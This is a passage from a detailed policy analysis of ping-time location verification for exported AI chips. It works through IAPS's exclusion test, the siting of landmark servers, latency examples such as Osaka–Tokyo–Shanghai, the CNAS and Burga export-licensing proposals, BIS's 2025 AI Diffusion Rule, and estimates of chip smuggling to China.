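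The delay-based methods that IAPS surveyed had errors of 10 km to 1,000 km. In the more accurate methods, the landmark servers first ping one another many times to establish how delay relates to distance in that region. Kohls and Diaz (2022), cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, combine the measured distances by optimisation, adjusting a guessed position step by step until it fits them as well as possible. The best result IAPS found was a median error of under 10 km, with excellent server coverage.

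IAPS doubted that such results would carry over to smuggled chips. Researchers had developed most of the methods for cloud customers who want to know whether the cloud company has moved their data abroad to save money. The company has little reason to spend heavily on deceiving the test, but a chip smuggler may have a strong reason to do so. Real networks of servers are also patchy. In every study IAPS surveyed that tried to locate a machine this way, the machine was closer to the edge of the estimated area than to its centre.

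More recent work has not solved the general problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* included the verification of hardware location among its research questions in July 2024. In 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* still treated converting delay into distance and combining several distances as technical challenges. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) described a test on a cloud GPU, with public measurement servers as landmarks. The circles around the servers overlapped in an area the size of a continent. The test did not rule out one false location in northern Europe, which the researchers could reject only with other evidence, such as which network the machine belonged to. It could still disprove any claimed location outside the overlap.

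IAPS's answer to the anti-smuggling geolocation problem is an exclusion test, which only has to disprove a location. IAPS compared it to work by Gondree and Peterson (2013), who checked a claimed location rather than searching for an unknown one. Brass and Aarne wanted the test on chips soon and suggested that chip companies start by experimenting with the chips most at risk of diversion.

### The parts

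IAPS thought the design needed only a few things:

1. Every chip has its own secret key, in protected storage such as a Trusted Platform Module.
2. A firmware interface lets the chip's security module answer challenges, with only limited access to the rest of the chip.
3. An application on the chip handles communication with the landmark servers.
4. The landmark servers are ordinary off-the-shelf machines with fast connections, preferably inside data centres. They check signatures, calculate distances and share their results with each other or with a central server.

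The design is software-only if chips already contain the hardware it needs. IAPS expected that a firmware update could adapt the existing security modules on Nvidia and AMD chips for this purpose. It had better grounds for Nvidia, whose GPUs have processors that support cryptographic operations, than for AMD, whose chips it said only "likely" have something similar. It also left open where the keys would be kept and which protocol the chips would use, and acknowledged that it had described the cryptography only broadly. It is therefore reasonable to expect, but not established, that the design needs no new hardware. IAPS also envisioned manufacturers adding the software before the final sale, so it did not explain how chips already abroad would get it.

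IAPS also put precise timekeeping on its list, but the design can work without it. In the paper's simplified account, the chip sends a message containing the current time and the server calculates how long the message took. That would require a chip clock that the owner cannot tamper with. If the server times the whole round trip, as in the exchange described earlier, only the server's clock matters. A chip that locks itself when it leaves its permitted region may still need a reliable clock to track how long ago it last passed a check.

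The off-the-shelf servers need extra protection, since a false reading from one would undermine the check. IAPS would limit each server to the few programs it needs and keep it in a locked cage. It recommended installing servers directly in data centres to avoid network congestion and detours.

However, a good connection at each end can't fix a slow route in between. Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, measured delays between servers near the two ends of long-distance fibre routes in the United States. The round trip was within 25% of the time implied by the fibre's length on only 11% of the routes. Between Salt Lake City and Phoenix, for example, 943.6 km of fibre should give a round trip of 9.25 ms, but the fastest they measured was 15.1 ms. Some fibre providers deliberately add spools of extra cable so that they can sell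 faster and slower services.

IAPS did not settle whether chip makers or an agency such as BIS should run the checks. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald restated the design, proposing that chip makers set up the servers and that BIS periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check with the nearest one. This fits Brass and Aarne's description of the scheme as a way for owners to make verifiable claims, rather than a way to secretly track them. The description would fit less well if a chip shut down whenever its owner failed to prove its location.

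### Where the servers have to go

A server can clear a chip only if the forbidden country is far enough away, so IAPS needed a rule for placing servers. A location L is "in-coverage" if

min‖L − R‖ > D

Here R is any point in a forbidden country, so the left-hand side is the distance from L to the nearest forbidden territory. D is the greatest distance the measured delay allows. A place is covered if the nearest forbidden territory is farther away than D.

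L must be the server's position, because the distance is measured from the server, as in the LessWrong post's formula. IAPS calls L "a given geographic location", which a reader could easily take to mean the chip's declared site. Suppose a chip registered in Tokyo answers a server in Osaka after 10 ms, which makes D 1,000 km at fibre speed. The nearest part of China, the corner where it meets Russia and North Korea, is about 1,080 km from Tokyo but only about 957 km from Osaka. A chip there could therefore have replied in the same time, although measuring the distance from Tokyo would seem to rule it out. Brass and Aarne's maps correctly put the server at the centre.

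The IAPS paper estimated that several servers each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from China and Russia. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia would need more, roughly one for each major city or subregion. The paper put the total at several dozen at most, and suggested regulators could use fewer by ignoring places unlikely to host large clusters. The low numbers for Africa and South America assume that China and Russia are the main concern. In 2024 Country Group D:5 also included Libya, Sudan and Venezuela, and several servers per continent could not prove that a chip in a neighbouring country was outside them.

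Measurements of real networks show why the border regions need so many more servers. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the median internet delay is 3.1 times the minimum possible at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 2.1 times the minimum for a straight fibre. If a permitted chip is 100 km from a server, its delay will therefore typically allow for a distance of up to 310 km by the vacuum-speed rule, or 210 km by the fibre-speed rule. To pass, the chip must be no more than about a third as far from the server as forbidden territory is, or about half as far by the fibre-speed rule. For the stricter vacuum-speed rule, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* calculates a ninth on its pessimistic assumption and two-thirds over ideal fibre. A third is a sensible planning figure, though half of all routes are slower than the median and would require the chip to be closer.

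By that measure, a server in Sydney, more than 7,000 km from China, would easily cover Melbourne, Brisbane and Adelaide. Gdansk, Poland, is only about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. At fibre speed, a server there could rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply came back within 1 ms, so it would typically cover chips up to about 50 km away.

Servers further west can't make up for this. Microsoft's *Azure network latency* gives a median round trip of 16 ms between its Polish cloud region and the one in northern Germany, for the month to 19 June 2024. At fibre speed, a chip with that round-trip time could be up to 1,600 km away, about the distance from Berlin to Moscow. The same table lists 8 ms between the two South Korean regions, not the 10 ms that the LessWrong post took from it. That is still about twice the 3.9 ms within which a server in Seoul would have to receive a reply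 to rule out that the chip is in China.

### Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai

IAPS illustrated the exclusion test with a Japanese company that buys a controlled AI chip. In one scenario, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. In the other, it resells the chip to a forbidden Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. IAPS assumed for this example that Tokyo had no landmark server, so the nearest one in both scenarios is in Osaka.

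The delays are real ones from WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics*, which give the average of 30 pings between servers in different cities. IAPS states them as one-way times, 4.665 ms from Tokyo and 24.24 ms from Shanghai, so the round trips would be 9.33 ms and 48.48 ms. At fibre speed, the greatest possible distances from Osaka are:

Tokyo: 200 × 4.665 = 933 km

Shanghai: 200 × 24.24 = 4,848 km

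The circle for the Tokyo chip does not reach China, so IAPS concludes that the chip is not in China. The circle for the Shanghai chip includes nearly all of China and all of Japan, so the chip could be in either country, and IAPS would have officials investigate.

The Tokyo chip passes narrowly. Its circle stops about 24 km short of China, and the chip would have failed if the round trip had taken a quarter of a millisecond longer. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, also lists 9 ms between Osaka and a measuring point in the Tokyo area, so the figure looks sound. But the time depends on which network the chip uses. Microsoft reports 13 to 14 ms between its regions in eastern and western Japan, which allows a distance of 1,300 to 1,400 km at fibre speed. A chip that really is in Tokyo would normally fail on that network.

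North Korea is a further difficulty because its nearest point is roughly 770 km from Osaka, inside the 933 km circle. IAPS acknowledges this in a footnote, but answers that North Korea is so poorly connected to the internet that a chip there is extremely unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms, and that the traffic would look odd in other ways. This is probably right, but it depends on the state of North Korea's networks. Under the coverage rule alone, a response to Osaka in under 5 ms does not rule out a chip in North Korea.

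The result for China also depends on assuming fibre speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo reading gives

300 × 4.665 ≈ 1,400 km

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so under the stricter rule, the reply from the honest chip in Tokyo does not exclude Shanghai, where the smuggled chip is. To rule out all of China, the round trip would have to take less than 6.4 ms. Tokyo and Osaka are about 400 km apart, so the round trip would take 4 ms over a perfectly straight fibre, but it takes about 8.3 ms at Bozkurt and colleagues' median ratio. A typical connection would therefore also fail, and the one in the example is only a little slower.

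Still, the two chips are not hard to tell apart in practice, because one replies after 9 ms and the other after 48 ms. For a chip in Shanghai to reply to Osaka in 9.33 ms, the signal would have to travel in almost a straight line at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, and no ordinary internet connection comes close. The fibre-speed rule excludes some things that are possible but very hard to do, as well as the physically impossible things that the vacuum-speed rule excludes. That may well be enough for a regulator deciding which data centres to inspect.

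A landmark server in Tokyo would remove most of the difficulty. A reply to that server within 7.2 ms rules out China even if the signal travels at vacuum speed, and a reply within 10.8 ms rules it out at fibre speed. CAIDA lists delays of about 1 ms between machines in the same city for New York, Paris and Oslo. If Tokyo is similar, the delay would place the chip within about 150 km of the server even at vacuum speed, and China, North Korea and Russia are all far outside that radius.

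| Server and chip | Round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Is China ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka and Tokyo, IAPS's figure | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km | At fibre speed only |
| Osaka and Tokyo, Microsoft's network | 13–14 ms | 1,300–1,400 km | 1,950–2,100 km | No |
| Osaka and Shanghai, IAPS's figure | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km | No |
| Both in Tokyo, assuming a typical delay within a city | 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes, at either speed |

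IAPS's plan has a server for each major city in East Asia, so the example is deliberately harder than the plan. But a server in the same city isn't always enough. Where Bozkurt and colleagues had only a few groups of servers in one location, the median delay between the groups was often 10 to 30 ms. At 10 ms the vacuum-speed limit is 1,500 km, so the Tokyo chip would fail again even with a server very close by. The plan therefore depends heavily on the direct data-centre connections that IAPS recommends.

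Other Japanese cities would need their own servers. Fukuoka is about 490 km from Osaka, and at the median ratio, a ping would place a chip there only within about 1,030 km of the server, even assuming fibre speed. That is too far to rule out China.

### How often honest chips would fail

IAPS calls it a false negative when an honest chip fails the vacuum-speed rule, while the LessWrong post calls it a false positive because it counts a failed check as an alarm. Based on informal experiments, IAPS warned that more than 50% of checks might fail in this way, but it did not report which cities it had tried or how far the servers were from a border.

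The 50% figure is hard to interpret without those details, because the failure rate depends on where the servers are. With a server in Osaka, most honest chips more than about 310 km away would fail the stricter vacuum-speed rule, but few chips in Tokyo, Osaka or Fukuoka would fail if each city had a well-connected server. The warning is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that several dozen servers are enough. That many may be enough if the rule assumes fibre speed, but a regulator who insisted on the vacuum-speed rule would need more servers near China and Russia, or would have to accept many failures there.

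IAPS suggested that regulators might reduce the failures by calibrating each server for the delays normal in its region. A drawback, which the paper does not discuss, is that a calibrated test depends on the chip's traffic being normal, as a position estimate does.

The delays from Seoul show how badly a calibration could go wrong. The average delay to Shanghai was 356 ms, slightly longer than to Bratislava, so treating delay as a measure of distance would put Shanghai farther from Seoul than Bratislava is. The Shanghai figure looks like an outlier, because Microsoft's median between Seoul and Hong Kong was only 41 ms, and Hong Kong is more than twice as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. But a regulator can't assume that outliers will be rare, especially on routes into China.

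A delay like this does not undermine the exclusion test when the chip is in Shanghai, because that chip should fail. Detours between two permitted cities are more of a problem because they make a chip in a permitted city fail too.

### The case for a check that some could defeat

IAPS concluded that well-resourced adversaries could defeat the check but still recommended it. It compared the check to an email spam filter, which lets through the most cleverly written spam but stops most of what is carelessly written.

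Brass and Aarne expected the deterrent effect to vary across the three kinds of attacker that CNAS had described. A company that depends on its good name with regulators would not risk getting caught. Front companies might take the risk, but they would have to keep their chips' apparent locations plausible at every check, which Brass and Aarne thought was hard enough to deter most of them. A state that did not mind discovery would carry on, but it would still have to pay to maintain the deception. Any slip could expose its smuggling network or, if chips needed operating licences, leave it unable to use the chips.

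This is plausible, but the paper has no evidence on how many smugglers would give up. The comparison with spam also works only if most chips are smuggled by careless people. A check that stops careless smugglers would stop a large share of the chips if many small resellers do the smuggling, but far fewer if a few capable groups move most of them, because a group that learned to defeat the check could do so for every chip it handled.

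Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of delay-based checks as "high", the same as on-site inspections. They define this as difficult to evade even for well-resourced buyers with links to a state. The rating is hard to reconcile with IAPS's 2024 conclusion, or with their own statement that malicious actors can evade the method. They note that the ratings reflect their judgement rather than tests. A "medium" rating, which they define as meaningful assurance that a sophisticated actor could still get around, would fit the evidence better.

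IAPS's other argument, that the check would help investigators decide where to look, is stronger because it does not require the check to be hard to defeat. A chip warrants investigation if it stops responding or if its reported location is in the middle of the Pacific. IAPS expected regulators to watch groups of chips with the same buyer or shipping company, so that a run of failures could lead them to a front company or a dishonest shipper.

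Changes in a chip's response time can also suggest that it has moved. IAPS credits Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, with the idea of recording how long a chip normally takes to answer a given server and looking for sudden changes. If the Tokyo chip in the example moved to Shanghai, its round trip to Osaka would jump from about 9 ms to 48 ms. A regulator using the vacuum-speed rule could not have ruled out China before or after the move, but would notice the jump. A new internet provider or a change in routing could also cause a jump, so it would justify an inquiry but not prove smuggling.

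How much time the check saves investigators depends on how many legitimate chips fail it. Suppose, hypothetically, that smugglers have diverted 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a region, and that every diverted chip fails. If 10% of the legitimate chips also fail, officials have 10,900 chips to investigate, and about one in eleven is diverted, compared with one in a hundred if they picked chips at random. If half of the legitimate chips fail, as IAPS feared might happen under the stricter rule, the list grows to 50,500 chips and only about one in fifty is diverted. In reality, failures would come in batches, because all the chips in a data centre share its connection, and one visit could clear thousands.

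Signed replies could also make inspection visits more reliable. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. They suggest that inspectors first screen servers by serial number, then have a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically, which a replica cannot do.

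Officials need to know which chips should respond to pings and from where, so IAPS also wanted a central chip registry. Two years later, Avellar and Grunewald still described such a registry as something BIS could create.

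## CNAS and the Institute for Progress, 2024–2025: easier exports for chips that can prove their location

IAPS had worked out how a location check could run, but chip makers still needed a reason to build one. CNAS had already suggested access to export markets as a reward in January 2024. In a CNAS working paper that December, Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri applied the idea to location checks, proposing that the US government make chips with a location check easier to export than chips without one. In January 2025, BIS published a rule that named ping times as a way for data centres to show that their chips had not been moved. Later that year, Burga turned the export proposal into draft rule text in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, his chapter of the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook.

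Fist and Burga, who both held posts at IFP, took the technical design almost unchanged from IAPS, so their proposals are not an independent assessment of whether the location check works.

### Why location checks could start first

CNAS argues that export officials restrict whole countries, including many harmless buyers, because they cannot see who holds a chip after it leaves the country. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so developers need less hardware each year to build a model with a given dangerous ability. Controls meant to keep that ability out of the wrong hands therefore have to keep expanding, and each expansion gives foreign companies another reason to design products without American parts.

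Fist and his co-authors proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms as a solution. These are functions built into a chip or its housing that support a security or policy rule. They picked out three: location checks, offline licensing and "bandwidth bottlenecking". Bandwidth bottlenecking is close to RAND's fixed set, except that the exporter could change the limit after the sale. They gave country-level location verification as their example of a mechanism that is "implementable immediately", but wanted more research before higher-stakes uses.

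CNAS and the Institute for Progress argue in part that the pieces may already exist. Nvidia had attestation software for the H100 in early access, and CNAS thought it could already provide the core function, though security engineers have since questioned that view. CNAS also used IAPS's cost estimate of under $1 million.

A better reason, mostly implicit in the paper, is that a location check can be useful even if it is weak. A bandwidth limit or a licence has to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants it to run. CNAS points out that Nvidia explicitly excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100's security features defend against. An owner who gets round a bandwidth limit can build a bigger training cluster without anyone finding out, but if he avoids a ping by disconnecting the chip, officials at least learn that it has stopped responding.

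The difference is only one of degree, because an owner who could forge a reply would give officials false confidence. Checks could therefore begin "immediately", but no one could rely on them that soon against a determined smuggler. CNAS warned that rushed mechanisms could force bad trade-offs between security and usability. Its cautionary example is the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption device with a built-in back door that let officials read private data, which is far more than a ping reveals.

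For the harder mechanisms, CNAS wanted government research funding and common standards. One starting point is FIPS 140-3, a US standard that defines four increasing levels of security for processors that handle secret keys. Such a standard would also matter for location checks, because officials who offer easier exports for chips with "secure" location verification need a way to decide which chips qualify.

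### An Australian server and a chip in Indonesia

CNAS illustrates the exclusion test in an endnote, using the example of a server in Australia that pings chips sold to Indonesia. The test is much easier there than in South Korea, because Indonesia lies between Australia and China, and China is thousands of kilometres from any Australian server.

CNAS gives no distances and no cut-off time. Both depend on which Australian city hosts the server, since the country is about 4,000 km across. The table is for a chip in Jakarta. Distances to China are to the nearest point on Hainan island and ignore the disputed islands in the South China Sea. Each cut-off is the distance to China divided by 150 at vacuum speed, or by 100 at fibre speed, as in the earlier formula.

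| Server in | Distance to Jakarta | Distance to China | Cut-off at vacuum speed | Cut-off at fibre speed | Fastest reply from Jakarta over straight fibre | Estimated typical reply from Jakarta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 2,700 km | 4,100 km | 27 ms | 41 ms | 27 ms | 56 ms |
| Perth | 3,000 km | 5,600 km | 37 ms | 56 ms | 30 ms | 62 ms |
| Sydney | 5,500 km | 7,200 km | 48 ms | 72 ms | 55 ms | 114 ms |

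The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the minimum time for the route from Jakarta at the speed of light in a vacuum by 3.1, the median ratio that Bozkurt and colleagues found.

Perth is the best of the three sites, although Darwin is closer to Jakarta. No chip in Jakarta could pass the vacuum-speed rule from Sydney over fibre, because a reply would take 55 ms even over a perfectly straight cable, and the cut-off is 48 ms. The margin from Darwin is practically zero. Perth leaves some room, but a typical reply would still miss its more generous cut-off by about 6 ms.

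That estimate may be too pessimistic for this route. A long undersea cable can be more direct than the average internet connection, and a reply over 3,500 km of cable each way would take 35 ms, fast enough to pass in Perth under either rule. So the Australian example could work, but only from the right city and over a direct cable. Over an average connection, the result would be hard to interpret, because a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 6,000 km from Perth, could in principle reply in 60 ms, slightly sooner than is typical for a chip that was actually in Jakarta.

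A server in Jakarta would remove most of this difficulty. China is about 2,700 km away, which gives a cut-off of 18 ms at vacuum speed. At the median ratio, chips up to roughly 870 km from the server would pass, including those in Surabaya. CNAS's example explains the principle well, but IAPS's advice to put servers near the chips is a better plan for Indonesia.

### The server's clock or the chip's clock

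The same endnote gives two ways to run the check. In the first, essentially the exchange described earlier, the server keeps time. In the second, the chip pings the server and times the answer itself. If the chip cannot confirm that it is outside the restricted regions, it slows itself down without an official having to notice the failure or decide how to respond.

CNAS notes that the self-timed version would need much stronger hardware security to prevent tampering. The reason becomes clear from a list of what each version has to keep out of the owner's control:

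| What has to be trustworthy | If the server keeps time | If the chip keeps time |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The chip's secret signing key | The chip's means of recognising a genuine server |
| Clock | On the server | On the chip |
| Server positions and restricted regions | On the server | On the chip, with secure updates |
| Calculation of the limit | On the server | On the chip |
| Response to a failure | Officials investigate | The chip slows itself |

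A chip-timed check places nearly everything in the owner's building, not just the key and the function that signs with it, as in a server-timed check. The owner also has a stronger motive to interfere, because he loses computing power if the chip fails the check, whereas failing a server-timed check prompts a letter from BIS. The chip's clock matters most, because an owner who could make it run slow could make a distant server seem close.

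Honest owners would also be worse off. A data centre in Jakarta with an average connection to Perth would have its chips slowed because of its internet provider, and would then have to persuade somebody to restore their speed. For that reason alone, a chip-timed check would need servers much closer to the chips and a way for owners to appeal.

CNAS's operating licence is a compromise between the two, because the server does the timing and only the penalty depends on hardware in the owner's hands. In December, Fist and his co-authors again suggested combining location checks with licences, this time for countries where buyers are likely to re-export chips illegally. They also said they were not advocating a switch that would let officials turn off chips at will.

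CNAS does not say outright which version it considers ready, but IAPS's cost estimate and the hope of using Nvidia's existing software make sense only if the server does the timing.

### A better licence for a better chip

In December 2024, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to dozens of countries that US officials suspected of passing them on to China. BIS applied a presumption of approval to licence applications for most of these countries. CNAS proposed keeping that presumption for chips with secure location verification and adopting a presumption of denial for chips without it. Its examples were sales to the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

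This offer would merely let a chip maker keep the access it already had, so it works as an incentive only if the company expects tighter rules otherwise. That expectation was reasonable at the time, because BIS had widened its controls in October 2023 and again in the week before the paper appeared, and CNAS expected more expansions. A company that expected a new administration to relax the rules would have had much less reason to invest.

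The checks were also meant to help BIS target its export rules more precisely. If chips sold to one country kept disappearing, BIS could restrict that country, or a few companies in it, without restricting its neighbours. However, missing chips alone would not show who had diverted them.

CNAS took encouragement from BIS's October 2023 request for technical proposals. But BIS had asked for ways to limit the training of large AI models, which a location check does not do, so the request fits usage limits much better. In an endnote, CNAS also mentioned a more direct incentive. The government would promise to buy a certain number of chips with the required features, or subsidise their sale. That would reward chip makers without threatening them, but it would cost public money, whereas a licensing rule costs the Treasury very little.

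### Ping times in the January 2025 rule

A month after the CNAS paper, ping times appeared in US export regulations. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended some form of chip control to most of the world. It also created National Validated End User (NVEU) status, which would give a data-centre operator BIS's advance approval to receive controlled chips in a particular country. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a government notice to exporters, the status was open to companies based or located in most countries, but not in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5.

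BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what applicants had to submit. The last item, for NVEU applicants only, is an overview of their ability to verify that the chips have not left the approved country, "e.g. from the ping times to nearby secure servers". Burga wrote in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook that BIS made NVEU status conditional on the ability to verify location. The text is a little weaker, because it requires only a description, gives pings as one example, and sets no standard of accuracy.

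The item also has the data-centre operator do the checking. CNAS and IAPS had wanted outsiders to be able to check an owner's claims, and a ping allows this only if someone other than the owner controls the server and sees the reading. The phrase "secure servers" may have been meant to cover this, but the item does not specify who should run them.

The NVEU requirement is loosely worded, but it sets a harder task than CNAS's example. CNAS wanted to show that a chip was not in China, whereas an NVEU applicant had to explain how it would know that a chip was still in a particular country, such as Indonesia. If signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a server in Jakarta can rule out China with any reply inside 18 ms, but ruling out Singapore, about 890 km away, takes a reply in just under 6 ms. Chips near a land border would need a server closer still. A server in Australia would be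 useless, because any circle around it that includes Jakarta also includes a good deal of territory outside Indonesia.

BIS was not going to depend on pings in any case. Its conditions for validated end users also required:

- a full count of chips at each site twice a year, including any that the operator had lost, moved or resold
- a secure chain of custody during shipping, with thefts and losses reported within 30 days
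- constant guard patrols, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time
- for NVEUs, an arrangement between the operator's government and the United States

Applicants also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. A ping would add an easy check between inspections. But the operators who met these requirements would also be among the least likely to smuggle. A front company that meant to ship its chips to China would be unlikely to apply for a status that required guards, audits and a twice-yearly count, and could look for a less demanding route under the same rule.

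### Burga's proposal: 200 chips or 1,700

Burga thought the AI Diffusion Rule left such a route open through Low Processing Performance (LPP), a licence exception for buyers of relatively small amounts of computing power. As he describes it in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, each company in a partly restricted country could receive up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $42.5 million, every year without an export licence. There was no limit for the country as a whole. Since shell companies are quick to set up, he expected LPP to be the weakest part of the controls.

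Burga proposed lowering the cap to 200 chips a year in countries with a higher risk of diversion. A buyer there could still receive up to 1,700 if the chips had a new "High Security" certificate from BIS. The lower cap would apply in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS had restricted in 2023, and in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. He left out Taiwan because he considered it a key strategic ally, although the earlier IAPS research that CNAS cites had listed it as a likely place for re-export to China. He wanted BIS to revise the list once location data showed where chips were going missing.

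At Burga's prices, the certificate would be worth up to $37.5 million a year in additional sales to each such buyer. If adding a location check cost a chip maker close to what IAPS estimates, these sales would be a very strong incentive to add one. But the incentive would apply only to sales to buyers who wanted between 200 and 1,700 chips. Larger buyers would need a licence or validated status anyway, and orders below 200 chips could go ahead without a location check. The new rule would make it harder to smuggle chips through many small buyers, but it would not help officials find those chips.

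Burga called this general approach conditional export controls. BIS would state which security properties earn a chip lighter treatment, including properties that no chip yet has, and let companies work out how to provide them. Chip makers would have to prove that their chips have these properties, for example by paying independent experts to attack the chips. BIS would then approve a whole chip model at once instead of reviewing each shipment. Burga argued that this suited BIS because it had too few staff to test the chips itself. BIS would still need people able to judge the companies' evidence, and he suggested borrowing them from the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

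His main precedent is from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if it was encrypted to a strict standard. Cloud companies adopted the standard and now advertise it. This shows that companies will pay for security to avoid paperwork. But encryption was a mature technology in 2016, and data owners want it to work, whereas a location check has to work for the government, sometimes against the wishes of the chip's owner.

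### Sixty days for location, ten months for usage limits

The appendix to Burga's chapter contains draft rule text. To earn the certificate, a chip would have to meet these requirements:

1. From 60 days after publication of the rule, the exporter and BIS can easily verify, perhaps every month, that the chip has not moved to an ineligible country. Ping times are the example given.
2. From ten months after publication, the chip becomes much less useful for forbidden activities, especially AI training, for instance because its operating licence is revoked or its connections slow down.
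3. The security features are tamper-resistant or tamper-evident, and costly to get round. Ideally, the cost rises with the number of chips.

The draft joins the location and usage requirements with "and/or", so it is unclear whether chips must meet one or both. If either is enough, a chip maker could add a location check after 60 days and never develop usage limits. If chips need both after ten months, the timetable is very tight. In the main text, Burga says some mechanisms may need years of research before companies can implement them securely. Petrie, the most optimistic of the earlier writers, thought licensing firmware could be in use within a year, and CNAS had allowed 18 months to four years for adequate hardware security. Ten months makes more sense as the earliest date BIS would accept usage limits than as a deadline for everyone to have them.

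The 60-day timeline for location checks rests on Burga's view that advanced chips already have the necessary functions. That may be enough time to release software, but somebody would also have to set up the landmark servers and record which chip belongs where. Tamper protection is the main problem, because the draft requires it from the start. If existing chips lack it, none could earn the certificate in 60 days, however good the pings were. Burga responds that deceiving the check on a large scale would probably mean defeating thousands of chips individually, which perhaps only a state-backed group could do. If true, this would meet the requirement about rising costs, but he cites no test of it.

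In the draft, Burga also tells BIS to focus on avoiding "false negatives", meaning smuggled chips that appear to be in a permitted country. IAPS had used the same term for the opposite error, in which a chip in a permitted country fails the check. Burga's emphasis is sensible for an export rule, but it favours the vacuum-speed limit, under which more legitimately located chips fail. Burga does not say how many failures a certified chip model could have before BIS withdrew the certificate.

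He is more confident about privacy, and calls the method fully privacy-preserving because it locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles. This is broadly right about location. The server's operator also learns from the check that a particular chip is switched on and connected, which a company might prefer to keep private, but learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

Burga did not think location checks needed an incentive. He wrote that requiring them on all exported chips would be reasonable, since the method is well understood, and that the case for conditional controls was stronger for features that still need research. IFP returned to such features in August 2025 with *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by Ammann and Dalrymple that proposes a much broader hardware programme.

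### After the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month, amid protests from industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, as Morrison Foerster recounts. The item about ping times was still in the published regulations in June 2026, but it had little practical effect because the rule was not being enforced. In November 2026 BIS rescinded the regulations implementing the rule and stated that it had never enforced them.

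The January 2025 text is therefore evidence that BIS officials found the method plausible enough to mention, but it produced no data on how many chips would pass, what a check would cost a data centre, or whether BIS would have accepted the results.

Burga's proposal also lost its basis, because it relied on LPP, which was part of the same rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed several of the rule's licence exceptions in November 2026 and kept one for chip manufacturing, so LPP appears to have gone. Without it, the caps of 200 and 1,700 chips have no effect.

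The simpler version in the CNAS paper would be easier to revive. Four of the five countries in the November 2026 rule were on Burga's list, and BIS could promise to approve exports there more readily for chips that can prove their location. The rule's exception for companies with a US parent depends instead on who owns the data centre.

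## CNAS and IAPS, June 2025: location checks in an anti-smuggling programme

CNAS published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) on 11 June 2025, a month after the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Grunewald and Fist wanted chip makers to add a location check, which Burga's export proposal would have rewarded, as part of a wider campaign against smuggling. The campaign would also include stricter screening of buyers, a database of exported chips, more help from the intelligence agencies, rewards for whistleblowers and a larger budget for BIS.

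Grunewald and Fist took the technical method from IAPS and added an estimate of how much smuggling occurs and a procedure for catching it.

### How many chips reached China in 2024

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They also estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

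The paper uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total many times, with random values for each uncertain quantity, to show how widely the total could vary. The simulation covers two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, placing large orders and sending part of each to China.

| Kind of smuggling | Uncertain quantity | Range in the simulation |
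|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Sellers in China | 38–150 |
| Shell companies | Chips sold per seller per month | 17–1,000 |
| Cloud fronts | Companies involved | 1–10 |
| Cloud fronts | Chips each company buys per year | 10,000–100,000 |
| Cloud fronts | Share of those chips sent to China | 40–99% |

Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only shell companies were smuggling on a large scale, a 20% chance that cloud fronts were too, and about a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

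Some evidence supports the estimated number of sellers. Wall Street Journal reporters found about 70 sellers openly advertising restricted chips and verified 25 of them, and the authors' own search turned up a similar number. Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. The geometric midpoints of the two shell-company ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year in total, which is close to the published median. But the news reports the authors collected suggest an average of only about 200 chips a year per seller, which would be 15,000 a year for 75 sellers.

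The authors allowed for much higher sales because some reports describe single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because reporters may have missed the largest smugglers. That is reasonable, but the figure of 140,000 therefore depends heavily on a judgement about unreported sales.

Their search of three Chinese online marketplaces is a partial cross-check. They found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for the others, which would imply a total of just under 100,000. The authors acknowledge that some listings were probably fake, and big deals probably never appear online. The total also measures stock in December 2024 rather than a year's smuggling.

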